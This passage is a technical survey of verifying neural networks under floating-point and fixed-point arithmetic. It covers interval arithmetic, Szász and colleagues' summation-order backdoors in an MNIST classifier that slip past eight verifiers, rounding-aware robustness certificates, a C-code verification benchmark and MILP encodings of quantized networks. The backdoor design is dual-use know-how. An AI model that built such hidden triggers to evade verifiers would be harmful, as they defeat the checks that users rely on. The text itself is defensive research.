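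Rounding every bound in the safe direction is not enough either, because interval arithmetic is only certain to cover the order of operations that it follows itself. For example, if it adds 1 + 1 + 2^53 from left to right in double precision, every intermediate result is exact, and both the lower and the upper bound are 2^53 + 2. A machine that starts with 2^53 loses each 1 to rounding and gets 2^53, which lies outside the interval. JET, the solver by Tsao and Talbot, has the same limitation, because its careful rounding protects a calculation about the real-valued network.

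Szász and colleagues also prove that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce the lowest possible total. They suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

They then built sums of this kind into the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used. One neuron adds constants, and its total determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. That total depends on how the machine does the arithmetic, whatever the image. In the table, M is the number at which adding 1 stops having an effect, which is 2^24 in single precision and 2^53 in double.

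| Network | Sum, from left to right | Exact total | Total that triggers wrong labels | Verifier set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | M + 1 - M, with M = 2^24 | 1 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | M + 1 - M, 15 times, with each M split into four parts | 15 | Anything except 0 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 2/512, then + M - M | 2 | 0 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 ones, then + M - M | 512 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

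The ten set-ups cover eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN in three versions, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A set-up passed if it declared none of the first 100 test images robust. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them, RefinePoly and RefineZono, passed Order2. The study attributes this to luck, because their wider intervals or a different order of additions may have covered the bad total.

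The exact totals explain most of the pattern. In Order1, the real-valued network gives wrong labels, and every verifier detected this. In Order2 and Order3, the real-valued network works normally, so "safe" can be a correct verdict about it, and an exact checker would accept a proof. The same holds for the Precision network, except in the test of single-precision β-CROWN, where the switch is reversed so that double precision triggers the wrong labels. Exact arithmetic gives the same total as double precision here, so β-CROWN's "safe" verdict appears to have been wrong about the real-valued network too.

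The modified classifiers label 98.11% of the test images correctly in normal operation and 0.11% when the backdoor is active. Szász and colleagues ran each Order network in eight environments, using PyTorch or Flux (a Julia library) on an ordinary or graphics processor, with one or ten images at a time. Order2's backdoor became active in one environment, which was Flux on a graphics processor with one image at a time. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1's accuracy was 98.11% for ten images at a time and 0.11% for one.

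Order3's backdoor never became active in these environments, so nobody had observed the order of additions that the verifiers failed to cover. The paper argues that verifiers should cover every possible order, because listing the ones a complex system might use is very hard. This may be too strict for a user with one fixed, well-documented machine. If the order is known and never changes, interval arithmetic that uses the machine's order, precision and rounding is practically sound.

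### Running the machine and modelling it

With an exact certificate, anyone can check a safety verdict for the real-valued network without rounding, just as they can check a counterexample. Counterexamples still have an advantage for the deployed network, because a tester can replay one on the system itself without knowing how its processor, compiler or library works.

A safety proof has no such shortcut, because it needs a model that specifies the number format, how each operation rounds, and which orders of addition can occur. Order1 shows that even the number of images processed together can matter. If the model leaves out something the machine does, the machine may still violate the property even if the proof is flawless.

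The difference between showing that a system can fail and showing that it is safe is even greater when the system's order of additions varies. One bad output shows that such a system can fail, but no number of good outputs shows that it can't.

### Using the margin to absorb rounding errors

A model can omit rounding steps if a known number E bounds the difference between the deployed and exact outputs on every allowed input. Then, if the exact output is always below t - E, the deployed output is always below t.

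For the running example, E is easy to calculate. A floating-point subtraction is off by at most u times the exact result, where u is about 6·10^-8 in single precision.

1. The difference x - 1/2 is at most 3/2 in size, so its error is at most 1.5u. The ReLU cannot enlarge this error.
2. The difference h1 - h2 is at most 1 in size, so the last subtraction adds an error of at most u.
3. Together, E = 2.5u, or about 1.5·10^-7.

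For t = 0.6, the verifier therefore searches for an input with y ≥ 0.6 - E, which is about 0.59999985. The multipliers for the two leaves still work, because they now give 0.59999985 ≤ 0 and 0.59999985 ≤ 1/2, which are both false. The margin was 0.1, and E is less than two millionths of it. In 16-bit floating point, u is about 0.0005 and E about 0.0012, so the proof still succeeds. In an 8-bit format with four significant binary digits, u is 1/16 and E is about 0.16, which is larger than the margin, so the proof fails.

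For t = 1/2 + 10^-9, the proof fails even in single precision. Subtracting E moves the search threshold below 1/2, and x = 1/2 becomes a solution. The original certificate is still valid for the real-valued network, but no choice of multipliers can refute constraints that have a solution. (In this small network, the subtractions that affect the output happen to be exact for every single-precision input, so the property does hold on the machine. Proving it takes an argument about the individual operations, which the bound E leaves out.)

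Other properties without a margin do fail in floating-point arithmetic. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. This property has no margin, because the two inputs being compared can be arbitrarily close. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a single-precision counterexample in which the input 15 produces 0.9375 and the input 15.0000029 produces 0.93749994.

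The bound E also protects against the backdoors of Szász and colleagues. For Order3 in double precision, the terms include M and -M, so the standard bound for a sum of 514 terms is about 1,000. The exact total is 512, so an error within this bound could produce the total of 0 that triggers the wrong labels, and a verifier that uses the bound cannot declare the network safe. The bound holds for every order of additions, so nobody has to find the worst one, but it can be much larger than any error that actually occurs.

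### Robustness certificates that account for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) applied this idea to whole test sets. Instead of using MILP, the method computes a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the correct label's lead over a rival can shrink as the input changes. If the lead at an image exceeds L·ε, no change with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) of ε or less can alter the label.

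This check is sound only for the real-valued network. Murray tested an existing formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. He found 30 false certificates for each of three image classifiers, but only for distances of about two millionths or less. A search among ordinary 8-bit images found none at the distances normally used.

He then changed the MNIST classifier's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel the effect in the output layer. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 98.33%, and the exact certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual distance. For 24 of these, the search found an allowed image that the single-precision network labelled differently. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, adding four million, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

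The new method bounds the rounding error layer by layer. It multiplies the error coming into a layer by the most that the layer can amplify it, then adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no value can overflow. An image passes if

measured lead - L·ε - E1 - E2 > 0

where E1 bounds the rounding error at the image itself and E2 bounds it at every allowed neighbour. Both are necessary because the lead is measured on the floating-point network. A MILP proof that bounds the exact lead for all neighbours would only need to subtract E2, as in the running example.

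The method rejected all the false certificates. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for ordinary networks in single precision, to show how much the method reduces certification. The last column uses an additional run of each network in double precision to tighten the error bounds.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case error bounds | Tightened bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
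| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

Certifying one input took less than 17 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that took at most a few minutes per network. CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the permitted change, and larger values cause larger rounding errors. The method certified no inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

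This is the only response described here that handles whole test sets in milliseconds per input, but the networks are fully connected, with hidden layers of up to 1,024 neurons, and were trained to keep L small. The theory assumes that the machine rounds every operation separately, which excludes fused operations and some hardware-specific routines. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but here too the program that runs has no formal proof. It is a separate certifier of about 2,000 lines of Python.

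MILP verifiers that account for rounding in the deployed network exist only on a small scale. According to Murray, one of them, FMIPVerify, was tested on images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

### Verifying the program code

Another approach is to verify the code that computes the network. Software verifiers analyse C programs, in which the number format and the order of operations are explicit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* introduces NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a benchmark of 912 such programs with known answers. They range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, which is fewer than the smallest network in Murray's tests has.

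Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, they returned a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. CBMC returned the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones, all false alarms. PeSCo wrongly reported ten programs as safe, all of them networks built from logical formulas. ESBMC, which the study's authors help to develop, returned 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

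The most realistic programs are 331 problems converted from earlier neural network competitions. Only CBMC solved any of them, and it solved 80. The networks in this group have two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons.

Software verifiers also have bugs. Older versions of ESBMC gave up to 295 wrong answers on the benchmark, which the researchers traced to a faulty algorithm that had gone unnoticed until an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones.

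After the conversion to C changed the model, the researchers reran the known counterexamples on the new code and dropped two of the 208 violated properties because none of their counterexamples still worked. They had nothing to rerun for the properties that competition verifiers had declared safe, so they had to trust those verdicts.

### Networks that run in integer arithmetic

Many small devices run neural networks in fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with an agreed scale. With two binary digits after the point, 6.125 becomes the integer 24, which stands for 6. The rounding follows a fixed rule, so an MILP can describe it exactly, and Mistry, Saha and Biswas show how in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

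After a multiplication, the device shifts the result to the right and drops the extra digits. Shifting 55 by two places, for example, gives 13.75, which the device rounds down to 13. MILP solvers have no rounding operation, so the encoding introduces a whole-number variable k with

13.75 - 0.75 ≤ k ≤ 13.75

and 13 is the only whole number that fits. Further constraints describe the ReLU and the rule that values too large for the format are replaced by the largest one that fits.

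Ordinary verification can correctly prove a property of the original network that does not hold for the fixed-point version on the device. In one small example by Mistry and colleagues, the original network's output is always at least 2.09375, but the fixed-point version can output 2.0625.

On most of the benchmarks, the encoding was about ten times as fast as earlier methods based on bit-level logic. In a preliminary trial, Gurobi solved all 500 properties tested on a collision-avoidance network in about 18 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the constraints. The networks are still small. The largest digit classifiers have two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each needs 278,485 variables.

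The encoding models the device exactly, but Gurobi solves it in floating-point arithmetic, so a "safe" verdict comes without a proof. Gurobi's tolerance can also let it accept a wrongly rounded value. To cover all shifts in a network with B-bit numbers, Mistry and colleagues recommend replacing the 0.75 in the example with 1 - 2^(-2B). If a result is already whole, the constraint then excludes the next lower number by only 2^(-2B). This gap is about 1.5·10^-5 for 8-bit numbers, but for 10-bit numbers it is just under 10^-6, Gurobi's default tolerance. The solver could then report a false counterexample, which replay in integer arithmetic would expose.

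An exact solver has no such tolerance. The weights in this encoding are integers and the scale factors are powers of two, so a solver such as SCIP could in principle write a certificate with short numbers. That certificate would apply to the device's own arithmetic, provided the constraints correctly describe the network and the device.
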